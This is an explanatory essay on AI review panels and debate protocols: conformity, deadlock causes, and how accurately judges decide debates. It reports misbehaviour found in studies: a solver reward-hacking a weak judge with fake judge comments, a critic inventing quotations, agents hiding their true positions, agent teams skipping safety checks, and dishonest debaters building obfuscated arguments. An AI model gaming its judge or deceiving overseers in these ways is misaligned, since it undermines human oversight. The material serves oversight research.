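A panel can also agree because nobody checked the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams that built software together without debating. Each team had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to meet both requirements, so the teams had to choose between them.

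The researchers compared one AI agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, made up of a manager and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most about 5 for two other models.

The suggested cause is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to act less when others could act instead. Each programmer worked on its own part. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real patient data, to notice that it was missing sepsis cases, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. Across the five models tested, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than the team. Among runs that were alike in these three respects, the difference shrank to 4 points.

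Srinivasan and colleagues caution that they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so they can't be sure the behaviours caused the gap. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours explained only 16% of a smaller gap, and even that could be due to chance.

Review by specialists, fellow programmers or the manager didn't reliably fix the problem, even when the reviewers' instructions stressed the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably work either. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with one programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file.

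A review panel might fail in the same way. Suppose five models review the payment code and each assumes that another has simulated a slow bank. All five approve, but none has given way to the others because they never disagreed, so measures of sycophancy wouldn't detect the problem. The overseer could check the log to see whether anyone ran the test, and could prevent the problem by naming one reviewer to run it. These experiments didn't test review panels, though, so we can only guess whether this would help them as much as it helped the programmers.

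### Telling persuasion from copying

An overseer can adapt these controls to their own panel. They need past code changes whose faults are now known, including some the reviewer judged correctly in the first round and some it got wrong. The overseer asks the reviewer to reconsider each change in three ways: with no peers, with an opposing verdict, and with an opposing verdict and its reasons. Here is an invented example with two reviewers.

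| What the reviewer sees | A corrects a wrong verdict | A abandons a right verdict | B corrects a wrong verdict | B abandons a right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request to look again | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| An opposing verdict | 40% | 25% | 60% | 45% |
| An opposing verdict with reasons | 75% | 25% | 65% | 60% |

The top row shows what each reviewer does by itself, so only changes beyond it are due to peers. A peer's verdict without reasons moves both reviewers by 20 or 40 points whether or not it is right, so they are copying it. Adding reasons helps A correct 35% more of its errors without making it abandon more right verdicts, so A can distinguish good arguments from bad ones. For B, reasons add 5 points when the peer is right and 15 when the peer is wrong, so they mislead B more than they help it.

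Reporting the two kinds of cases separately is important because a reviewer that merely follows the majority can also show a net gain.

The top row is also needed to identify which reviewers are easily led. On Shu's panel, models changed between 0.7% (GLM-5-Turbo) and 26.1% (Doubao-Seed-1.6) of their verdicts after one exchange, and they ranked almost identically when their peers' verdicts were random. These rates alone don't show that the models that changed most often are conformists, because a model with unstable verdicts would also rank high in both conditions, and would change its answer just as often with no peers.

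These tests describe a reviewer's habits and can't show why it changed its mind in a particular debate. For a single case, the overseer can test the argument instead. Suppose the objector to the payment code withdraws after a peer claims that the bank ignores repeated requests. The overseer can ask a new reviewer, which has seen neither the votes nor the debate, whether that claim answers the objection. Better still, the overseer can send the same payment twice to the bank's test system. If the claim is true, the objector was right to withdraw, even if it did so only to agree with the others.

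## Why some debates never reach agreement

Reviewers who are free to change their minds usually end up agreeing, as Shu's panel did on nearly every program. Debates stay split for different reasons. The reviewers may be following an instruction to be critical, or none of them may have the right answer, and the logs can look much the same in both cases. The agreement theorems rely on conditions whose failure could explain a split, but language models probably violate several of them before the debate starts. An overseer usually has to change one thing and run the review again to find the cause.

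### Disagreement that comes from the instructions

A debate with fixed sides ends in disagreement because the rules require the sides to disagree, and milder instructions can have a similar effect. Qian had pairs and trios of models discuss 50 survey questions on political and social issues, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. For each reply, a model was given a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to stress-test the other's position, or no instruction about tone. It then reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering and which survey answer it now preferred.

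Across six combinations of group size and model mix, the models reported strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones. A separate model that saw neither the instructions nor these reports judged the replies in much the same way, so the difference was also present in the text of the replies. But in every combination, at least 92% of final answers to the survey questions matched the same model's first answer. An overseer who judged these debates by their tone would have learned mostly which instruction the models had received.

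Hostile instructions also made some panels look more divided than others. When two copies of the same model debated, 12.0% of their hostile replies leaned towards disagreement, compared with 43.7% when the two models came from different developers. Yet pairs from different developers changed their answers about as rarely as the copies did.

In another test, Qian privately told one model in a pair to oppose the message it had just read. The other model then leaned towards disagreement in 76.0% of its replies, up from 25.7% in ordinary debates. It changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. Appointing a devil's advocate can therefore make a debate look deadlocked while hardly changing the other model's answers.

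Sometimes the debate procedure also causes models to disagree. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), one round of ordinary debate raised the share of questions with no majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2% on one dataset and from 5.6% to 14.2% on another. When the models had to name a ground for each claim, the share after debate was 0.4% on both. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal debates, found that telling models to criticise earlier answers encouraged unnecessary doubts. In one case, all three models correctly matched a statement to an article of law, then rejected the match after a mistaken objection in the second round.

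The natural test is to run the review again without the roles or the tone instruction. Asking each reviewer for a private opinion is easier, but it detects a different problem. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) gave ten models roles such as a junior researcher and a senior academic deciding whether to submit a paper. At each turn, each model made a public statement and a confidential one. When the story made it risky for one model to disagree openly, that model's public and confidential positions differed about 40% of the time, compared with about 3% otherwise. So a private question can reveal a disagreement that a reviewer is hiding. But when the roles only gave the two models reasons to favour opposite sides, their confidential positions nearly always matched their public ones, so a reviewer that objects because of its role will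 probably object in private too.

If the panel needs its roles, the overseer can swap which model plays each one. Suppose the "security reviewer" objects to the payment code and the "performance reviewer" approves it. If the two models trade roles and the objection moves to the other model, the role produced it. The objection may still be right, because a role can direct a reviewer's attention to a real bug. An objection that names a specific fault still needs checking.

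### Reviewers who won't move, and reviewers who won't stop moving

Qian's debates also show entrenchment, in which a reviewer keeps its answer regardless of what its peers say. For two of the models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, Qian could read the probability that the model assigned to the answer it already held, which averaged above 90%. After a peer pushed back, this probability rose by 3.0 percentage points for Qwen and fell by 1.3 for Inkling. The objections did weaken Qwen's agreement with its own reasoning, though they didn't change its conclusion. In 46 of 55 cases, its most likely rating of its own earlier statement dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" when it read the peer's argument instead of neutral filler.

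Much of this firmness appeared as soon as a model had answered. Qwen gave its chosen option a probability of 45.9% when it saw only the question and 93.0% once the text included its own answer. Qian attributes the increase to having stated an answer. However, the models had reasoned before answering, and the first measurement allowed no reasoning, so the reasoning may explain some of the increase.

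A reviewer's written defence is weak evidence of whether it considered the objection. Batra and colleagues made models answer before writing any reasoning. The models that ended up keeping their previous answer had already chosen it at this point 97–99% of the time, whether or not they had just read their peers' responses.

Entrenchment has limits, though. The models in Qian's study agreed with each other most of the time, so they often had no reason to change. Qian's figures imply that after a peer disagreed, models changed their answer roughly 22% of the time when they came from the same family and 11% when they came from different ones. When a model changed its answer, it usually also reported agreeing with the objection. The survey questions have no right answer, so a model that kept its answer wasn't making a mistake.

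A debate can also fail to settle because the reviewers change their answers too readily. In *MADIAVE* (2025), where models debated the attributes of products, some debates didn't converge because one or both models kept changing their answers. Suppose reviewer A approves the payment code while B rejects it, and each then adopts the other's verdict at the same time. They still disagree, and they could go on swapping until they reach the cap on rounds.

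Entrenched and oscillating reviewers can end with the same split vote, but entrenched reviewers repeat their verdicts in earlier rounds while oscillating reviewers keep changing theirs. If reviewers reply in turn, they can't swap verdicts simultaneously. To test for entrenchment, an overseer can give the whole exchange to new copies of the same models that haven't yet committed to a verdict. If copies of both models mostly choose the same side, the original reviewers' earlier commitments probably caused the deadlock. The overseer would still need to check that side's argument, because the copies may share a mistake.

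### Items that also divide people

Some questions would split a panel of careful humans too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three doctoral students apply the same written rules to texts from 14 political science studies. They classified 100 texts from each study, for example by whether a text contained negative campaigning. The researchers measured how divided the models were on each text with

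Gini impurity = 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer "yes"

This measure of disagreement is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they are evenly divided. Two dissenters out of 13 give 0.26. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, the models' average was 0.075 on texts that the students classified unanimously and 0.250 on texts that divided them. In the other seven studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

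To test whether the disagreement came partly from unclear rules and not just difficult texts, the researchers rewrote one study's rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students also wrote the paper and were classifying the same texts a second time, so their improvement may overstate the effect of the new rules. But most of the recent models, which had no memory of the first attempt, also moved closer to the students' classifications. Two small, older models did worse, perhaps because the new rules were harder to follow.

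An overseer can run the same test by clarifying the rule and starting a fresh review. Suppose the shop's requirements don't say whether the software should retry a payment when the bank's answer is unclear. One reviewer may call a retry correct while another calls it a bug, and debating the code further won't settle which behaviour the shop wants. *Disagreement as Data* (2026) likewise found that disagreements between models exposed vague and overlapping categories in the rules the models were applying.

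Software review contains many questions of this kind. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) analysed ratings of 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change. Six volunteers had scored each message from 0 to 4. All six gave the same score for how well the message described the change in only 8.5% of cases. In nearly half, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. The researchers argue that a single correct rating may not exist for such criteria.

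Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range instead of forcing an answer when items remain contested under the best available rule. Suppose a panel reviews 200 commit messages and finds that 120 are clearly good, 60 are clearly bad and 20 remain contested. The panel would report that between 60% and 70% of the messages are good.

### Same reasons, different verdicts

Clearer rules don't help when reviewers understand the case but disagree about what matters most. *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, a 2026 workshop paper by Wawer and Chudziak, proposes finding such cases by comparing reviewers' reasons as well as their verdicts. Five copies of one model separately decided whether to remove social media posts, each instructed to emphasise a different concern, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. The researchers scored how similar the written explanations were and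 sorted 600 posts into four categories. They then compared the categories with how much human raters had disagreed about the same posts.

| What the five copies gave | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Similar reasons, different verdicts | 85 | 0.81 |
| Different reasons, different verdicts | 361 | 0.76 |
| Similar reasons, same verdict | 23 | 0.67 |
| Different reasons, same verdict | 131 | 0.36 |

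One proposal is that when reviewers describe a post similarly but reach different verdicts, they are weighing the same considerations differently, so a human should decide. When they describe it differently, they may lack context. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) turns this into default rules. The system sends the first kind of disagreement to a human, seeks more context for the second, and automatically accepts the verdict when the reviewers agree, unless the stakes are high.

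The 600 posts support only part of this scheme. People disagreed more about posts that split the models, but the difference between the two kinds of split (0.81 versus 0.76) was not statistically significant. Automatic acceptance also looks risky when the copies agree for similar reasons, because people disagreed about those posts nearly as much as about the ones that split the models, though only 23 posts fell into this group.

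A larger test did better. In *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026), the two kinds of split averaged 0.81 and 0.73 on 1,000 posts. The method also identified the most contested posts better than measuring how much the explanations differed. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases, was 0.59 instead of 0.51. The advantage disappeared when all five copies had identical instructions, so the method depends on disagreement that the researchers deliberately created. Wawer and Chudziak also accept that it can't show whether people disagreed because they had different values, lacked context or rated carelessly.

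A more direct test is to give every reviewer the same priorities. Suppose two reviewers agree that a longer wait before retrying would prevent some double charges but lose some sales. If they reach the same verdict once the overseer tells them whether avoiding double charges or keeping sales matters more, their dispute was about priorities, and the shop's owner should set those priorities.

### Agreement on the fault but not the remedy

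Reviewers can also agree that something is wrong and still never approve the result, because they want different fixes. Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* describes an example, though it is a single run reported by one security software vendor. An AI programmer had to add a safer way for users to change their email address, requiring a password and a code sent to the old address. It built the new procedure correctly but left in place an older function that changed the address immediately, so anyone using that function could bypass the new check.

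The reviewers all recognised the bypass, but they proposed different fixes. One said the old function should "reject" requests containing an email address, another said it should "strip" the address out, and a third said it should "ignore" the address. The programmer model received these as separate items on a list. It first made the function reject such requests, which broke other software that routinely sent back the whole user record. It fixed that problem, and then four reviewers reported the bypass again. After three rounds and about half an hour, the run reached its limit with the bypass still present and 37 findings, 7 serious enough to block release.

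Contrast Security mainly blames the conflicting wording. But it also says that the fix required one function to follow a rule enforced in another, which is hard for a model that revises one file at a time. A single run can't separate these explanations. The three instructions also conflicted less than they seem to. Stripping the address and ignoring it both leave the old address unchanged and let the rest of the update through, so the only choice was whether to return an error. An overseer could test the wording explanation by giving the programmer model one agreed instruction and running the revision again. If the bypass remained, the wording was probably not the main obstacle.

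The company says most of its runs converge, so the case shows that this failure can happen but not how often. In a log, it would appear as a finding that returns round after round while the proposed fix keeps changing. Asking reviewers two separate questions, whether there is a fault and how to fix it, would also reveal the problem. Someone can then choose the fix once, before the next revision.

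### When every answer is wrong

In some debates, no reviewer has the right answer, and each may be able to find real faults in the others' work. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that at least one of ten copies of a small model, Ministral-3-8B, produced the right answer on 53.0% of the difficult school mathematics problems they used. On the other 47.0%, voting among the copies' answers could not have produced the right one.

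Larger and more varied panels also have this problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them (5.2%). The share that every model tested got wrong was 7.9% for programming tasks and 12.7% for graduate-level science questions without answer options. These figures include both questions on which the models gave the same wrong answer and questions on which their wrong answers differed.

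If β is the share of cases in which every reviewer is wrong, then for any vote or judge that must pick one of the reviewers' answers,

accuracy ≤ 1 − β

A debate can exceed this limit only by producing an answer that nobody gave in the first round. The limit is easy to overlook on multiple-choice questions, where one of many models may pick the right option without knowing why. The same is true when a review panel only has to say "correct" or "incorrect", because even the side with the right verdict may have misunderstood the bug.

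To work out β, an overseer has to count how often all the reviewers were wrong together in past cases, because it can't be derived from how often pairs of them err together. Suppose three reviewers are each wrong in half of all cases and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated, so each pair is wrong together in 25% of cases. One such panel has four equally common outcomes, in which either nobody is wrong or one of the three possible pairs is, so all three are never wrong together. Another also has four equally common outcomes, but in these either exactly one reviewer is wrong or all three are, so they all fail together in 25% of cases.

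New evidence is the best test for this cause, and probably the best remedy. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared debates with and without document search. On questions that require facts from several sources, search reduced the share of wrong final answers from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three to seven models made no significant difference, and assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect. The study counted all wrong answers, many of them from debates that ended in agreement, but the comparison suggests giving a stuck panel more evidence before adding members. In *L-MAD*'s legal debates, too, copies of one model couldn't fill gaps in each other's knowledge.

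Pitre and colleagues also found that models persisted with a wrong view of the problem in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Part of that difference is true by definition, since a group that never abandons a wrong view will rarely get the right answer. An overseer who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether the reviewers' view is wrong, but can look for an assumption they all share. If every explanation of the payment bug assumes the bank replies within a second, a test with a slower reply might show that all of them are wrong.

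### Finding the crux

To choose the right evidence, the overseer needs to know the crux, which is the premise or step the disagreement depends on. Models seem to be poor at predicting the crux when asked.

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had a model forecast 59 college basketball games nine times each, using the same set of scouting reports. They asked the model in advance to predict the cruxes, meaning the factual questions its forecasts would disagree on. Separately, they compared every pair of finished forecasts to list the actual cruxes. They then pooled the two lists and grouped cruxes that were essentially the same question. Only 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes, compared with 39.2% when the researchers randomly shuffled the labels "predicted" and "actual".

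For one game, the model predicted that the crux would be whether free throws would decide the game. But two of the finished forecasts disagreed about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game, a fact anyone could look up. Extracting cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better than predicting them, but still missed many.

An overseer should therefore wait for the reviews, take two that disagree, and have another model list the factual claims they differ on. Reber and colleagues tested this only on forecasts, mostly with small models, and left open how to extend it to code changes. In the payment case, the comparison might show that one reviewer assumed the bank discards repeated requests and the other assumed it doesn't. The overseer could settle that with one call to the bank. If both reviewers accept the answer and still disagree, something else is causing the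 disagreement, perhaps their priorities or their instructions.

### Telling the causes apart

Every test that reruns the review needs a control. A request to look again resolved most of the splits on Shu's panel, so a panel that agrees after the overseer removes its roles might have agreed anyway. The overseer should also repeat the review unchanged, several times if possible, and check whether the altered version resolves the split more often.

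A debate can fail to reach agreement for several reasons at once. The comparison below covers these reasons except for arguments too long for anyone to check, which are mainly a problem for the judge.

| Cause | Signature in the log | Test | Response if the test confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed disagreement | Critical tone, but answers stay the same | Rerun without roles or tone instructions, or swap the roles | Ignore the split itself, but check any specific fault a reviewer named |
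| Entrenchment | Each reviewer repeats its verdict and defends it | Show the exchange to new copies that haven't answered | Stop the debate and test the disputed claim |
| Oscillation | Reviewers keep changing their verdicts | Have them reply in turn | Use the first-round votes or outside evidence |
| Unclear rule | Reviewers read the requirement differently | Clarify the rule and start a fresh review | Have the owner of the rule decide what it means |
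| Different priorities | Reviewers accept the same facts but weigh them differently | Give every reviewer the same priorities | Have the person responsible set the priorities |
| Disputed remedy | The same fault returns while the proposed fix changes | Ask about the fault and the fix separately, then try one agreed fix | Choose one remedy before the next revision |
| Missing or conflicting facts | Reviews rest on different factual claims | Compare finished reviews for the crux and look up the answer | Give the answer to every reviewer |
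| Every answer wrong | Reviewers find faults in each other's answers, or all share an untested assumption | Supply new evidence that could refute all of them | Seek a new answer from a better-informed source |

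## How accurately a judge decides an unresolved debate

When reviewers still disagree at the end of a debate, an overseer can ask a judge to decide between them. The judge usually knows less about the question than the reviewers do, so the overseer needs to know how often such a judge picks the right side and whether a different kind of debate would leave the judge less to decide.

### Checking one step instead of a thousand

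The case for fixed-side debate is that a liar must defend every part of a false argument, while an honest opponent needs to expose only one false part. Suppose a model argues in 1,024 steps that the payment code is correct, which is more than the judge can read. The model splits the argument in half and claims that both halves are sound. If the conclusion is false, at least one half contains an error, and the opponent chooses that half. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after ten splits a single step remains for the judge to check. An argument of a million steps would need only about ten more splits. Irving and colleagues proved that perfect debaters could help a judge with limited computing power decide problems far harder than those it could solve alone.

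*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work in a code review. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

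The plan requires an honest debater who can tell which part contains the error and a judge who can recognise the error once only one step is left.

### What the judge couldn't see

The best early results came from tests in which debaters argued about a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge couldn't read. The judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael reports that human judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy when members of a university debate team argued the two sides.

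Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found the same with AI debaters, and their judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Their AI judge accepted the single adviser's answer about 90% of the time, which may have made consultancy look worse than it would with a judge that was less easily persuaded. But *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a better-calibrated judge, which also became more accurate as the debaters improved.

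These debates may have helped mainly by giving the judge evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. The 2024 experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues included mathematics, coding and logic problems with no hidden text. On those problems, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat letting the weaker judge answer alone. An overseer can therefore expect a judged debate to help more when the reviewers have seen logs or files that the judge hasn't than when everyone has the same code.

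### Human judges and weaker AI judges

Newer experiments without a hidden text give different results for people and models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only explored the idea. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

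People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) likewise reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser. But the questions behind the 57.6% figure each had two possible answers, so that result is only slightly better than guessing, and an overseer who relied on one such judge would still be wrong in about four cases out of ten.

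The AI judges started with much higher accuracy than the human judges and mostly gained little. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges produced a significant gain. When similar AI judges discussed the case, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, so a panel of judges can lose information through conformity, as a panel of reviewers can.

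Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related claim that the debaters hadn't discussed. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, and they conclude that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. But the increase was not statistically significant, so an overseer shouldn't assume that a judge who has settled one dispute about the payment code will be better at settling the next.

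### When a critic is worth hearing

Elasky and colleagues tried to find out when debate helps an AI judge that can see the whole problem. One model, the proposer, answered a programming or logic problem. A critic with no assigned side then said whether it agreed, and both argued for their views before a weaker judge. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with those it gave after hearing only the proposer. They scored the judge from 0 to 100 on how well it identified both right and wrong answers.

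| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The gains came mostly from rejecting wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had an objection to read. Five pairings can't show which of these conditions matters more, especially as both were present or absent together.

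An overseer can still test for them before relying on a judge by having the critic and the judge separately grade past code changes whose faults are now known. The overseer can also read the judge's reasoning to check whether it traced the critic's example through the code. The debate can be short, because removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single objection provided nearly all the benefit.

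### Reviewers that learn to win

A judge's accuracy can decline if developers use its decisions to train the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. With no critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained such comments. The solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

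The researchers then also trained the same model to act as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. But this worked only when the critic had a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length.

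The judge was weaker and easier to deceive when the researchers stopped it from reasoning before it answered. The critic often invented quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made this weaker judge more reliable, but had made no difference with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals among debaters that hadn't trained against the judge, so a right of reply may matter most when a critic has learned to bluff and the judge can't easily check its claims. After debaters train against a judge, the overseer should measure the judge's accuracy again, because debaters that win more often may only have become more persuasive.

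### An error that nobody can find

Even a careful judge may be unable to settle a debate if the honest side can't locate the error in the dishonest side's argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no remedy for it.

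For example, a quick test can show that the product of two very large primes isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the product is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these ten claims is false, but can only guess which. If it picks the wrong range, the dishonest debater defends a true claim and wins. If the debate lasts six rounds, with the chosen range divided into ten again each time, the honest debater has a one in a million chance of guessing its way to the factor.

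An argument that the payment code is safe might similarly contain thousands of plausible claims about messages arriving in different orders. Suppose a reviewer simulates a day's trading and the accounts don't balance. The simulation shows that at least one claim is false, but not which one. The judge could accept this as evidence. Without such a test, the judge would see a long argument with no obvious flaw and an opponent who can't explain what is wrong. The judge would see much the same thing if the argument were correct and the opponent merely stubborn. More rounds won't help, because nearly every step the debaters examine will turn out to be true.

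### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which the honest side can win without finding the error. A prover divides its argument into smaller claims. An estimator says how likely the claims are to be true, singly and in combination, without attacking any of them. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a human to check. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it was wrong, by an amount determined by the size of the error.

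Suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true, and exactly one is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator can be certain that the argument fails and still give each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false:

average gain = 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover can't benefit from an error that it can't find either. If it knows where it is, it can benefit only by pointing to the error.

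An estimator can treat a sound argument in the same way. If all ten claims are true, giving each a probability of 90% is only slightly wrong, but together these probabilities can imply that the conclusion is false. The protocol therefore protects an honest prover only if the prover's argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its claims cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. Formally, if each claim is misjudged with probability at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ should be small.

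An argument that needs all ten of its claims has a ρ of 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to 10%. Suppose instead the claim is that most studies of a drug show it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is only 4, however many studies there are. By this standard, many overlapping tests support the payment code better than one long proof does.

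The honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller claim that its argument raises, and each claim must divide into only a few smaller ones. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of q × 2³ᵠ for q claims, so going from five claims to ten multiplies it by 65,536. If no stable argument exists, the prover loses even when its conclusion is true, so a loss doesn't show that the code is faulty. The guarantees apply to averages over many debates. An early version of the main theorem contained an error, which the researchers corrected by changing the definition of stability.

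Attempts to train such debaters have not yet succeeded. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models on questions about long stories. The prover hardly changed its behaviour, its smaller claims often had little to do with the original one, and the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach, rather than to model size, but they also list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. They didn't test obfuscated arguments. The result shows that the method is hard to put into practice, but it doesn't refute the theory.

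### Letting the reviewers concede

Another approach is to give the judge fewer disputes to settle. Jiang and colleagues did this by letting models adopt each other's answers, a method they call disagreement resolution. Before deciding whether to switch, each model identifies the crux of the disagreement and states how confident it is. When the discussion ends, a weaker model reads the transcript and gives the final answer.

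The researchers compared this method with fixed-side debate and several simpler alternatives. The table shows accuracy averaged over three sets of expert-level questions and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Fixed-side debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
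| Two separate explanations, no exchange | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Exactly one of the two models was right at the start of each discussion, so picking one of their answers at random would have scored 50%. The judges of fixed-side debates did no better. They did better when they read two explanations by models that hadn't seen each other's arguments, which suggests that the adversarial exchange made the right answer harder to recognise.

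Disagreement resolution beat fixed-side debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, but always trusting the stronger model would have been slightly more accurate. Because an overseer may not know which model is stronger, the researchers also removed questions at random until each model was right about half the time. Averaged over the 12 comparisons, disagreement resolution then scored 58.8% and fixed-side debate 42.4%, so the models tended to recognise the better answer. But on the hardest questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 led the judge to the right answer only about 35% of the time.

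These figures are little evidence of how well a judge decides a crux, because GPT-4o-mini accepted the models' consensus in 605 of 607 cases and only 12 discussions were still unresolved when they reached it. The method worked mainly because the stronger models had settled the question before the judge saw it. This may also explain why the method helped weak judges most. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the debaters, the weakest judges were 6.3 percentage points more accurate than with fixed-side debate, while stronger judges were about three points less accurate.

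Jiang and colleagues also prove that a weak judge does better when well-calibrated models are allowed to concede. If β is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), at least a fraction 1 − 8β of discussions end in correct consensus. This guarantee is weak for the models in the experiment, however, because the researchers counted "high" confidence as 0.75. Even a model that always reported high confidence and was always right would have a β of 0.0625, which guarantees correct consensus in only 50% of discussions.

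The method assumes that the models follow their instructions and reason in good faith. The researchers say that a dishonest model would threaten both kinds of debate similarly, but they didn't test this. Allowing concessions could increase the danger, because a dishonest model that never concedes wins whenever its honest opponent does. In a fixed-side debate, the honest model would keep arguing.

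### What the concessions hide

Leaving aside the rare cases in which the judge rejects a consensus or picks a third answer, accuracy under disagreement resolution is

accuracy ≈ share ending in correct consensus + (share still split × judge's accuracy on those cases)

Suppose 50% of discussions end in correct consensus, 20% end in wrong consensus and 30% remain split. If the judge is right on 55% of the split cases, overall accuracy is 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.55, or 66.5%. If the same judge instead decided every case after a fixed-side debate, and was equally accurate on all of them, overall accuracy would be 55%. Out of 1,000 cases, the first approach would get 665 right and the second 550.

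| Result | Fixed-side debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 550 | 665 |
| Wrong, with a visible dispute | 450 | 135 |
| Wrong, with no visible dispute | 0 | 200 |

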